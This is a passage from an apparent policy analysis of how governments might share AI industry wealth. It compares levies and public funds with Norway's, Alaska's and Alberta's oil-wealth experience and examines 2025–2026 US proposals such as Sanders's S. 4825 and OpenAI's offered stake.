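Once an AI company's shares trade on a stock market, a government can value the founders' holdings far more easily than when the company was private, because the shares have a public price. But the listing also makes it easier for founders and early investors to sell. Suppose they sell shares that cost them $1 billion to pension funds and foreign investors for $100 billion. The government can collect capital gains tax from the sellers who owe it. But if it imposes a levy on the company five years later, the cost falls on buyers who paid the full price, much as it did on some shareholders in Britain's privatised utilities.

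Founders can also get money out of their shares without selling them. A founder with $10 billion in shares might borrow $100 million to live on. US law does not count a loan as income, so she owes no income tax on it. If she keeps the shares until she dies, her heirs can sell them and pay tax only on any rise in value after her death, although her estate may owe tax. She would still owe a capital levy, because her shares minus the loan would be worth $9.9 billion. She would also pay a consumption tax when she spent the $100 million. A government that relied on capital gains tax alone could wait decades and receive little.

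Relocation is a much bigger problem for a state than for the federal government. A billionaire who moves from California to Texas usually stops owing most California taxes but still owes federal tax. The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live. Rich people who give up their citizenship may owe an exit tax, calculated as if they had sold their assets the day before.

A levy on the company avoids much of this. If an AI company has to issue new shares to a public fund, as under Altman's plan, every existing owner's stake shrinks by the same proportion, wherever the owner lives and whether or not she has borrowed against her shares. But the company could still try to escape the levy by moving its headquarters or selling valuable software to a foreign affiliate before the law passes. Data centres are much harder to move, so a government would have more power over a company that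 still needed data centres in its territory.

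## What oil wealth shows about early and late rules

People who want the public to own part of the AI industry often cite Norway's oil fund or Alaska's yearly dividend as a model. Neither is a simple example of acting early, because both governments set some rules before they had much oil money and added others afterwards. Oil fields also cannot move, which helped Norway raise taxes on companies that had already invested there.

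### Norway claimed the oil early and taxed it heavily later

In October 1962, the American company Phillips Petroleum offered Norway $160,000 a month for the right to explore the seabed off its coast. Few people thought there was anything to find, and Norway's geological survey had written in 1958 that the country could discount the possibility of coal, oil or sulphur there. According to Norskpetroleum's *Norway's petroleum history*, the government saw the offer as an attempt to obtain exclusive rights and refused to give one company the whole area. The industry association Offshore Norge points out that Denmark, by contrast, gave a single shipowner an exclusive concession to its entire continental shelf.

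Norway's main decisions came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1963 | The state claims the continental shelf and everything under it |
| April 1965 | The government announces the first licensing round |
| December 1969 | Phillips reports the first large discovery, Ekofisk |
| June 1971 | Ekofisk starts producing |
| 1972 | Norway creates a state oil company and adopts the principle of a 50% state share in production licences |
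| June 1975 | Parliament passes a special tax on oil profits |
| 1990 | Parliament creates the oil fund |
| 1996 | The fund receives its first deposit |
| 2001 | The government adopts a limit on spending from the fund |

Norway asserted its rights to offshore oil in 1963, when oil there was only a possibility. It did not have to buy anyone out, because nobody yet owned an oil field there. Huang and Manning, who suggest modelling a national AI fund on Norway's, mistakenly date the claim to 1967, when Esso struck oil.

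Norway began taxing oil companies heavily only after oil prices rose. In 1965, it wanted companies to explore, so it charged them the same company tax as businesses on land, plus a royalty that the economist Lund puts at 10 percent. After the price of crude oil quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, a government committee argued that the unexpected extra income came from the resource itself and should go to its owner, the Norwegian state. Parliament agreed almost unanimously and added a special tax of 25 percent to the ordinary rate of 50.8 percent. This reduced the amount companies kept from each extra $100 in profit from $49.20 to $24.20. Parliament raised the special tax in 1980, which reduced the amount to $14.20.

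According to Gjerde's *Tax protest from Amoco*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, Phillips, Shell and other companies responded by claiming that the terms of 1965 were binding agreements on tax rates, at least for a period. The government replied that Parliament could not have bound itself to keep a tax rate forever. A future government that wanted to cut taxes on AI companies could use the same argument.

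The increase deterred some investment. Chevron stayed out of the next licensing round, and Amoco abandoned a small field called South-East Tor after acquiring the supporting structure for a platform. But companies still developed the large fields that came to dominate Norwegian production. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, the government cut the special tax and let companies write off equipment sooner. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum records that five companies sued the government for compensation after a 1985 law retroactively changed how royalties were calculated.

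Norway now taxes oil profits at a combined rate of 78 percent, but in a way that discourages investment less. Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system* explains that since 2022 companies have been able to deduct investments immediately from income subject to the 71.8 percent special tax. Suppose a company with other oil income in Norway invests $100 million and receives $110 million a year later. Leaving aside ordinary company tax, the deduction saves it $71.8 million, so it spends only $28.2 million of its own money. It then keeps $31.02 million of the income, still a 10 percent return, because the state has in effect paid 71.8 percent of the cost and received the same share of the income.

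Norway's oil fund came last, with the first deposit made 25 years after production began. An expert committee had proposed the fund in 1983, according to the policy site SDG16+, but doubted that the state could commit itself to saving, as the Centre for Public Impact notes. Under a 2001 rule, governments limit what they spend from the fund to its expected real return, which they initially put at about 4 percent a year. At the end of 2013, when the fund held about 5,000 billion kroner, 4 percent was about 200 billion. The fund passed 20,000 billion kroner in 2024, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund in brief*.

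A fund started late can therefore still become very large, but it misses years of investment returns. Norskpetroleum's *Management of revenues* puts the fund's investment returns at 13,457 billion kroner by the end of 2025, roughly as much as the state's entire net cash flow from petroleum since 1996. At a real return of 4 percent, savings double in about 18 years, so money deposited in the 1970s could have doubled before the first deposit in 1996.

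Norway's experience supports setting ownership rules early and tax rates late. The state's 1963 claim of ownership gave it a strong reason to demand the extra income in 1975, but nobody could have chosen a sensible special tax in 1963 because nobody yet knew what the oil would be worth.

### What Alaska's constitution protected

Alaska began saving much sooner than Norway. Construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline started in 1974, and officials expected a lot of oil revenue when it opened. In 1976, while the pipeline was still being built, voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Permanent Fund, by 75,588 votes to 38,518 according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. The amendment requires the state to put at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties and some related revenue into the fund.

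The constitutional amendment lets the state use the fund's savings, called the principal, only for investments. Spending the principal would require another amendment. The income from those investments goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

In 1980, Alaska's legislature decided to pay residents some of the fund's income. Its first plan gave each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there the whole time would have received about $1,050, compared with $50 for someone who had lived there for one year. The US Supreme Court struck down this plan in 1982 because it treated residents unequally. The legislature switched to equal payments, and the first dividend of $1,000 went out that June. The money came from surplus oil revenue, not from the fund's income, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund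 Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*.

Later dividends followed a formula in state law. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $15 billion over five years, 21 percent would be $3.15 billion, and half of that would be $1.575 billion, or $2,500 for each of 630,000 residents.

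The state followed the formula from 1983 to 2015, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026). In 2016, the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

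One current and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, so that a governor could not veto the spending. Alaska's supreme court disagreed. The state constitution generally forbids lawmakers from reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to set priorities every year. The 1976 amendment exempted deposits into the fund but not the income it earns. Winfree (2017) wrote for the court in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

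Politicians have set the amount every year since. In 2025, they wrote a $1,000 payment into the budget bill, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). After inflation, it was the smallest dividend in the state's history. Governor Mike Dunleavy then proposed about $3,600 for 2026, but KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reported that this would use about half of the state's savings outside the Permanent Fund. The final amount was $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

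Dividends also varied under the formula, because investment income varied. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that they fell from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012. From 2016, however, residents could no longer predict their payment from the fund's results. A good year for the fund might bring them a larger dividend, or it might only help the state balance its budget.

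The state's need for the money has grown as oil revenue has declined. State law now sets the yearly withdrawal at 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, and that withdrawal has to cover both dividends and public services. It supplies more than 60 percent of the state's unrestricted general fund, according to an opinion article in the Peninsula Clarion. If the fund averaged $80 billion, the state could withdraw $4 billion. A $1,000 dividend for 625,000 people would take $625 million of that, while a $3,600 dividend would take $2.25 billion and leave much less for schools and other services.

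### Alberta, Britain and Iraq

Alberta created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in the same year as Alaska's but gave it no constitutional protection. The province began by depositing 30 percent of its revenue from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources. An ordinary law set that share, so the legislature could change it. The province halved the share in the early 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987, after oil prices collapsed. Alberta also paid no yearly dividend, so residents did not see a payment shrink when the deposits ended.

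Britain took a large share of its North Sea wealth but did not save it in a fund. In a Treasury illustration quoted in Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament, the government's share of net revenue from one field was 71 percent. The government established the British National Oil Corporation in 1976 and, according to Chick, limited the corporation's interest to 51 percent of new commercial discoveries. The corporation paid its revenue into a National Oil Account but could draw on it to finance its own activities. Oil taxes went into the ordinary budget, and governments spent the money as it came in.

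A government can still share oil revenue by spending it immediately, because hospitals and unemployment benefits reach many people. But this left Britain without a fund to help pay for them when North Sea production declined. A law that collects AI profits would leave open the same choice between spending and saving unless it also set rules for using the money.

In Iraq, an early agreement worked against the public. In 1925, while Britain controlled the country under a mandate, foreign oil companies obtained a generous concession. When an Iraqi government tried to raise port charges in the late 1950s, the companies' joint subsidiary, the Iraq Petroleum Company, responded by producing less oil (Thomassen, 2025, *The Iraqi Connection*). In 1961, Iraq took back the areas that were not yet producing, but it did not take over the producing fields until 1972, 47 years after the concession.

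An early contract can therefore lock in a bad bargain as well as a good one. A government that signs a profit-sharing deal with AI companies before it has the expertise to judge the terms could give up rights it later needs.

Norway benefited from Iraq's experience. Farouk Al-Kasim, a geologist who had been the Iraq Petroleum Company's highest-ranking Iraqi employee, moved to Norway in 1968 for family reasons. He became the industry ministry's first petroleum specialist and urged the state to develop its own technical knowledge so it would not depend on oil companies. Norway also had stable democratic institutions, while Iraq went through several coups between 1958 and 1968, so better advice alone cannot explain their different results.

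### Which rules lasted

| Rule | Who can change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's ownership of offshore oil, 1963 | Parliament | Still in force |
| Norway's special oil tax, 1975 | Parliament | Rate changed repeatedly, but the combined rate is still 78% |
| Protection of Alaska's principal, 1976 | Voters, by amending the constitution | Still in force |
| Alaska's dividend formula, 1982 | Legislature and governor, through each year's budget | Followed until 2015 |
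| Alberta's deposits, 1976 | Provincial legislature | Halved, then stopped in 1987 |

Constitutional protection is the most obvious reason Alaska had to keep making deposits while Alberta could stop. But Norway has built a much larger fund under an ordinary law, because its main parties have broadly agreed on how to manage the money. A country whose parties disagree fiercely about who deserves the gains from AI could not count on such agreement, so it would need a constitutional rule more.

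The dividend has survived, but its many recipients have protected it less well than some people expected. Over 600,000 of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents receive it. *Alaska Permanent Fund*, an encyclopedia article, argues that public support is strong enough to ensure the dividend's continuity, but that support did not prevent the 2016 veto or restore the formula afterwards. Recipients can also put pressure on the fund, since a politician who promises larger payments may have to draw down savings to make them.

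What happens when politicians cannot agree also matters. Alaska's principal stays invested unless voters amend the constitution. The dividend, however, requires a new decision every year, and the legislature needs a three-quarters majority to override a veto, so a governor with the support of just over a quarter of legislators can cut it. A payment that needs approval each year lacks much of the protection that an existing law usually has against repeal.

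A fund's separation from the government budget may be the hardest feature to preserve. Norway's fund is legally just an account at the central bank, so its spending rule does more than its legal form to keep the money separate. Alaska's withdrawal limit helps preserve the fund but does not reserve any of the withdrawal for residents. The United States has made even less provision for the company shares it recently acquired. Schena (2026) notes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that income from these shares returns to the government with no specific use defined in advance.

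An AI fund would face the same competition for its income, and perhaps much sooner. Suppose it earned $200 billion a year for dividends while the government lost $300 billion a year in wage taxes. Politicians would have good reason to spend the $200 billion on existing pensions and hospitals instead. A constitution could reserve a fixed fraction of the fund's income for dividends, or the government could give citizens the shares themselves so that the income never entered its budget.

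### Where AI differs from oil

AI companies already have private owners, so no government can claim them as cheaply as Norway claimed its seabed in 1963. The public has to buy shares, tax the owners or bargain with them. This favours early rules, because owners are likely to resist harder as their companies grow. But governments have already missed the point at which a claim would have cost almost nothing. In bargaining, they can still offer permission to use public land, build data centres or operate driverless vehicles.

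Norway and Britain used oil licences to acquire stakes at low risk. Under an arrangement called a carried interest, companies paid the state's share of exploration costs. Suppose the state has a 50 percent stake, and a company drills ten wells at $20 million each and finds oil in only one. The state would normally owe $100 million. With a carried interest, the company pays the full $200 million, and the state contributes only once there is oil worth developing. A government could make a similar deal with AI companies and receive shares only if a project succeeded. Companies would want something in return, however. Norway stopped making foreign companies carry the cost of its direct stakes in new licences when oil prices fell in 1986.

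AI companies can also move more easily than oil fields, and Norway's tax rates suggest that this matters. Between 2013 and 2018, Norway cut its ordinary company tax from 28 to 23 percent, partly because of international tax competition. According to *Taxation and investment decisions*, it raised the special oil tax at the same time so that the total rate on oil companies stayed the same. A late tax on AI software or profits might force a government to compete as Norway did for ordinary companies. A late tax on finished data centres would be closer to Norway's tax on oil, although data centres wear out and companies could build the next ones elsewhere.

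A company can leave before it has built anything as well as after, so mobility does not clearly favour early taxes. Mobility does favour buying shares early, because a public fund still receives its dividends if the company moves abroad. Countries could also cooperate, as oil-producing countries did. Oil companies could not move a field, but they could put pressure on one country by increasing production in another. Thomassen explains that oil-producing countries gained much more control after the members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, adopted a common policy in 1968.

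Norway's late tax was also politically easier than a late AI tax in the United States might be. Foreign companies dominated Norway's oil industry in its early years, while many owners of American AI companies can vote and spend money in American elections. Norwegians still had their jobs in 1975, so the government needed them as workers and taxpayers. Norway therefore showed that a democracy could tax new wealth late while its people kept their economic power. If transformative AI took that power away, the case for early rules would be stronger than the oil precedent suggests.

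Norway and Alaska saved oil revenue because future residents would not have the same oil to sell. AI does not run out, and income from it might keep growing. If it does, a government could spend more of its revenue each year without leaving later generations worse off, and a fund that started late could still receive large deposits. This is a reason to wait before deciding how much to save, provided that the government has already secured a way to collect the money.

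## Attempts to pass sharing laws in the United States in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2026, the US government had used leftover grant money to acquire a tenth of the chip maker Intel, OpenAI had discussed giving away 5 percent of its shares, and a senator had introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that US unemployment was only 4.3 percent. These attempts are therefore an early test of whether a country can pass a sharing law before AI puts many people out of work.

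### A tax of half the shares

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). The bill would make each large AI company issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, because 50 new shares would give the fund only a third. The fund would receive the same mix of share types that existing owners hold, so founders could not keep a majority through special shares with extra votes.

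After the first transfer, a company would owe the fund another share for every share it issued to investors or employees, although Sanders calls the tax one-time. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first transfer, so the fund and the private shareholders each own $100 billion. The company then sells $20 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth what it cost, which raises the company's value to $220 billion. The fund's half is now worth $110 billion and the new investors own $20 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $90 billion. They break even only if the data centre adds $40 billion to the company's value. A company could avoid this charge by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but many AI companies have no profits to reinvest.

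The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, chips and equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would therefore cover far more than the best-known developers and include companies that lose money. A company with $201 million in AI revenue would owe half its equity while one with $199 million would owe nothing, so companies near the threshold could manipulate their revenue to avoid the tax.

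Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the fund would take half of the AI business only. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would oversee the split. The separated AI business could not belong to a company outside AI or share directors with one, so Microsoft would apparently have to give up its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is very little time for a company whose data centres run both a search engine and a chatbot to decide which buildings, chips and engineers belong to which business.

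The bill also includes rules to prevent evasion. An AI company that moved its legal home abroad would generally still count as American for tax purposes if its former shareholders kept more than half of it, unless it did substantial business in its new country. Large customers would have to report their purchases from AI companies, which would help tax officials find sellers that had not paid. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough to give the fund a 60 percent stake.

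### Who would vote the public's shares

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. With exactly half the votes, it could block any shareholder decision that needed a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one. It would appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

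Sanders wants the public to have this power as well as the money. He told reporters that the commission could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, for five-year terms and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after they left. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the candidates would come from bipartisan lists. But under the bill, the Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats and the speaker of the House for the other three. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a party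 that controlled both chambers could draw up every list.

### Whether everyone would receive $1,000 a year

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. That is consistent with an annual payout of 5 percent, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

The companies may not be able to supply the money. Sanders expects it to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Many of them have no profits to distribute. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites a report that OpenAI projected in internal documents a loss of $14 billion for 2026. If the companies paid dividends worth 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive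 $70 billion, or about $206 a person.

The fund might make up the difference by selling shares, but supporters differ on whether it could. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its stock. The bill provides only that no payment may require a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the fund to sell shares regularly and think its stake is large enough for it to keep its influence. Selling 5 percent of its holdings in a year would reduce its stake from 50 to 47.5 percent. The fund would probably remain the largest shareholder in most companies, but it would lose its guaranteed power to block decisions.

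Congress would also have to approve the payments, and it could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. Alaska's dividend has competed with public services for money in the same way since 2016.

Sanders was asked what would happen if AI companies never made a profit. He replied that Americans could not lose money because the fund would get its shares for free (Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). That is true of the fund, but many Americans already own AI shares through their retirement savings. According to the Congressional Research Service, a group of large technology companies with significant AI activities makes up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The transfer would roughly halve the value of savers' holdings in any business it covered. But if the $7 trillion estimate is right, the fund would be worth about $20,600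 per person, so anyone with less than about $41,000 in those businesses would gain more through the fund than they lost.

### OpenAI's offer of a smaller stake

OpenAI had proposed its own Public Wealth Fund two months earlier, on 6 April (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. On its page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

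By July, the proposal had become more specific. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, citing the Financial Times, describes talks about a gift of 5 percent of OpenAI's shares, with other leading AI companies expected to join. The talks were still "conceptual" after more than a year. The Next Web (2026) values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the price investors paid in March. The Fulcrum estimates that similar gifts from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic would bring the total to about $800 billion.

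The table compares these stakes for a population of 340 million. The last column assumes that each fund could pay out 5 percent of its value a year.

| Source of the shares | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and other large AI companies | $800 billion | $2,350 | $118 |
| 50% of companies covered by S. 4825 | $7,000 billion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

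A gift from OpenAI alone would make almost no difference to a household that lost a wage. Even if the company became a hundred times more valuable, the yearly payment would rise to only about $630. Donated shares would at least belong to the public immediately, whereas OpenAI's former profit cap ended before it had paid anything.

Altman told Sanders in June that he agreed the public should own part of AI companies but could not support a stake of 50 percent, Munis reports. Others doubt that OpenAI's main aim is to share wealth. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Mallaby, who discusses the offer with his co-host Rebecca Patterson in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast,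 suspects that OpenAI wants investors to expect government contracts.

Anthropic has been more tentative. The findings in Sanders's bill list it as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund, but Anthropic raised that idea in a collection of proposals that it said did not necessarily represent its positions. Its later framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets out responses to unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. At 10 percent, Anthropic would prioritize expanding unemployment insurance. It suggests that basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity might be needed at the unprecedented level, where it is less certain about the right answers.

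The framework is not a contingent rule, because no tax or transfer would start automatically when unemployment reached a threshold. A government that followed it would still have to pass the largest sharing laws after many people had lost their jobs. Investment accounts for citizens could begin sooner, and Axios reports that Anthropic has also supported these, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

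### How the government acquired a tenth of Intel

The Trump administration has already acquired shares in technology companies, mostly without asking Congress for new powers. Congress had set aside about $52 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022 to support semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. In August 2025, the administration required Intel to give the government a stake of about 10 percent in return for unspent grant money from the act. Patterson and Mallaby count the deal among 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion.

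By July 2026, Intel's share price had risen by nearly 400 percent, according to Axios, partly because chip shares in general had risen sharply. The government's stake is worth much more as a result, but it produces cash only if the government sells shares or Intel pays dividends. No rule directs any of that money to citizens, so the stake is a public asset but not a sharing law.

A court may also reject the method. A lawsuit challenges it on the grounds that the government cannot own part of a publicly traded company without permission from Congress. Patterson notes that a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for such investments and in effect retroactively approve existing ones.

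OpenAI's gift would be harder to arrange because the government has no similar grants to exchange for the company's shares. In *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, the American Action Forum writes that Congress would have to create a fund, authorise an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to invest or sell them and how to spend the proceeds. President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that an executive order cannot create one.

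Trump has said he likes the idea of a public stake in AI, telling reporters in June that a partnership between the companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He prefers negotiated stakes to Sanders's tax, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* explains. His officials disagree on what to do with the shares. Munis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes what he calls the nationalisation of AI. The Congressional Research Service found that the administration had published no details as of July.

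### Whether public ownership would weaken competition

The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that customers might choose an AI company for its political connections instead of its products. Government directors could also help established companies lobby for rules that keep new competitors out.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that he did not want the government tied to one or two companies when a better one might appear. This objection is more convincing against a stake in one company than against Sanders's tax, which would apply equally to every company above its threshold. Under S. 4825, the fund would also own half of any better company that appeared, once that company's revenue passed $200 million.

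But owning half of every company creates another problem, because the fund may earn more if the companies don't compete on price. If one AI developer cuts its prices by 20 percent to win customers from another, the fund gains on its shares in the first and loses on its shares in the second. US law generally bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies, partly to prevent competitors from coordinating on prices. The bill would forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the fund's directors at every company would have the same goals.

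Large index funds already own shares in most competing companies, so common ownership is not new. But they do not own half of each company or appoint directors with instructions to pursue shared goals. A fund with non-voting shares would avoid most of this danger, but it would give up the control that Sanders wants.

The tax may harm the economy by discouraging investment more than either side has acknowledged. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the tax, unlike the administration's share purchases, redistributes heavily without spending public money. But a company that has to match every new share with a free one for the fund will find it expensive to raise money. Exempting shares sold for cash after the first transfer would solve this problem, but the fund's stake would then shrink as companies grew.

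### Whether a shareholder state would regulate leniently

Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, told Chalfant that government stakes would create a "built-in conflict of interest" whenever a new regulation might reduce a company's profits. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the government would lose about $4 billion on a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and $700 billion on a $7 trillion fund. Payments to households would fall, so voters might oppose the rule too. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) does not reject public ownership outright, but it similarly objects that such ownership would entangle the public interest with company profits.

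The conflict could affect safety decisions. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. A government that owned shares would have a financial reason to approve a release sooner. DeHaven adds that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

The Intel deal gives some evidence that officials favour a company the government partly owns. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, told Chalfant that competitors of companies in which the Defense Department had invested already feared they could not win contracts fairly.

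Supporters can reply that the government is already not a neutral regulator, because it collects 21 percent of corporate profits in tax and so gains when companies prosper. S. 4825 would also give the shares to a commission outside the regulatory agencies. The commission would have public safety as one of its goals, would have to publish its votes every quarter, and could not use the fund to rescue failing companies. These are real protections, but the president and Congress would still choose both the commissioners and the regulators, and they would want money for the yearly payments.

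The size of the fund therefore creates a dilemma. A 5 percent stake gives the government little reason to regulate leniently but would not support many people who have no wages. A 50 percent stake might support them, but it would give the government a much stronger interest in the companies' profits. A broad tax on consumption or on all profits would reduce this conflict because the revenue would depend less on AI developers.

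### What the June poll measured

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), about two-thirds of Americans supported the 50 percent transfer. The polling company surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, just as Sanders released the bill's text. All of them read that a proposed law would require AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". One randomly chosen group read that Sanders had proposed it, while the other read only that a senator had.

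| Sponsor in the question | Respondents | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" | 849 | 21% | 48% | 69% |
| Bernie Sanders | 841 | 24% | 40% | 64% |

The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample and about 4 points for each half, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance rather than to Sanders's name putting people off.

Much of the support may be weak. Most supporters chose "somewhat", and the question had no "unsure" option. When the same poll asked why AI companies propose regulations for themselves, 33 percent said they were unsure. The question about the transfer also left out the effect on retirement savings, the forced break-up of companies and the chance that payments would be small. Opponents would bring up all of these in a campaign.

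But support for public stakes crosses party lines. The Washington Times (2025) reported a smaller poll, of 600 people, in which 71 percent supported the government's policy after the Intel deal, and support was slightly higher among Republicans than Democrats. Voters who trust different politicians may accept the same kind of public asset, which would make a law more likely to survive a change of government.

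### Passing a law before jobs disappear

S. 4825 had one sponsor and no recorded action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, according to a mid-August copy of BillTrack50 (2026). Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Patterson expected Congress to do little more in 2026 once members left in August to campaign for the midterms. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters then have to reintroduce it.

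By July 2026, both Trump and Sanders wanted the public to own part of the AI industry, although the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence that AI had caused widespread disruption in the labour market. Anxiety about the future may be enough to start the debate, as 72 percent of Verasight's respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

Sanders also justified his tax by pointing to what companies had already taken, rather than what workers might lose. His bill describes AI as a public resource built from people's books, songs, computer code and conversations. This argument resembles the demands for compensation that Scheve and Stasavage found behind heavy wartime taxes on the rich. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies have private owners. If voters accept Sanders's account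 of where AI's value comes from, supporters of a sharing law could make their case without waiting for job losses.

So far, the government has acted quickly only when it could use existing powers and the company agreed. That approach tends to produce small stakes and leaves the use of the money undecided. Sanders's bill would settle much more, but to pass it Congress would have to override company owners who can spend freely in elections. Sanders told reporters that AI companies "have a gun at our heads" because they can finance campaigns against their critics.

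A modest law may therefore be worth more than an ambitious one. As an illustration, a 50 percent stake with a 2 percent chance of becoming law gives the public an average of 1 percent of the companies, while a 5 percent stake with a 40 percent chance gives it 2 percent. The smaller stake is worth more only if its chance of passing is more than ten times as high. Passing a modest law could also make a larger one harder to pass later, if companies argued that they had already contributed their share.

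One failed session is weak evidence that Congress can never pass such a law. Norway took seven years to create its oil fund after an expert committee proposed it, even though its parties largely agreed. But a delay would make OpenAI's offer more expensive to fulfil. If the company were worth $3 trillion, a 5 percent gift would cost $150 billion instead of $42.6 billion. Fortune reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving towards stock market listings, after which they would probably have to justify such a gift to many more shareholders.

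## Whether countries without AI companies can claim a share

Most people live in countries where no leading AI company has its headquarters. Their governments cannot make OpenAI or Nvidia issue them shares, and often cannot tax the companies' profits either. Under existing tax treaties, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if they come from a permanent establishment there, such as an office, branch or factory, as Head Topics' *OECD Updates Permanent Establishment Rules for Remote Workers* explains. An AI company with data centres in Texas can sell subscriptions to millions of people abroad without opening an office in any of their countries.

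These governments can still tax what their residents buy, and they can buy shares on open markets like any other investor.

### Taxing what residents buy

Suppose a country of 50 million people with a GDP of $500 billion spends 3 percent of GDP, or $15 billion a year, on foreign AI services. A 10 percent tax would raise $1.5 billion a year if it didn't reduce those purchases. That is 0.3 percent of GDP, or $30 a person. For the same tax to pay for public pensions at the OECD average of 7.7 percent of GDP, the country would have to spend 77 percent of its GDP on foreign AI.

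The money may also come from the country's own residents. If the AI companies add the whole tax to their prices, customers pay $16.5 billion instead of $15 billion. The government has $1.5 billion more to spend and its residents have $1.5 billion less, so the country has claimed nothing from the companies' owners. If the companies instead cut their prices so that customers still pay $15 billion including tax, the companies bear the whole tax of about $1.36 billion.

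A company with large profits can absorb a sales tax instead of raising prices, but one that barely covers its costs cannot. The tax therefore takes the most from foreign owners when AI companies are very profitable and customers would leave if prices rose.

### Buying foreign shares

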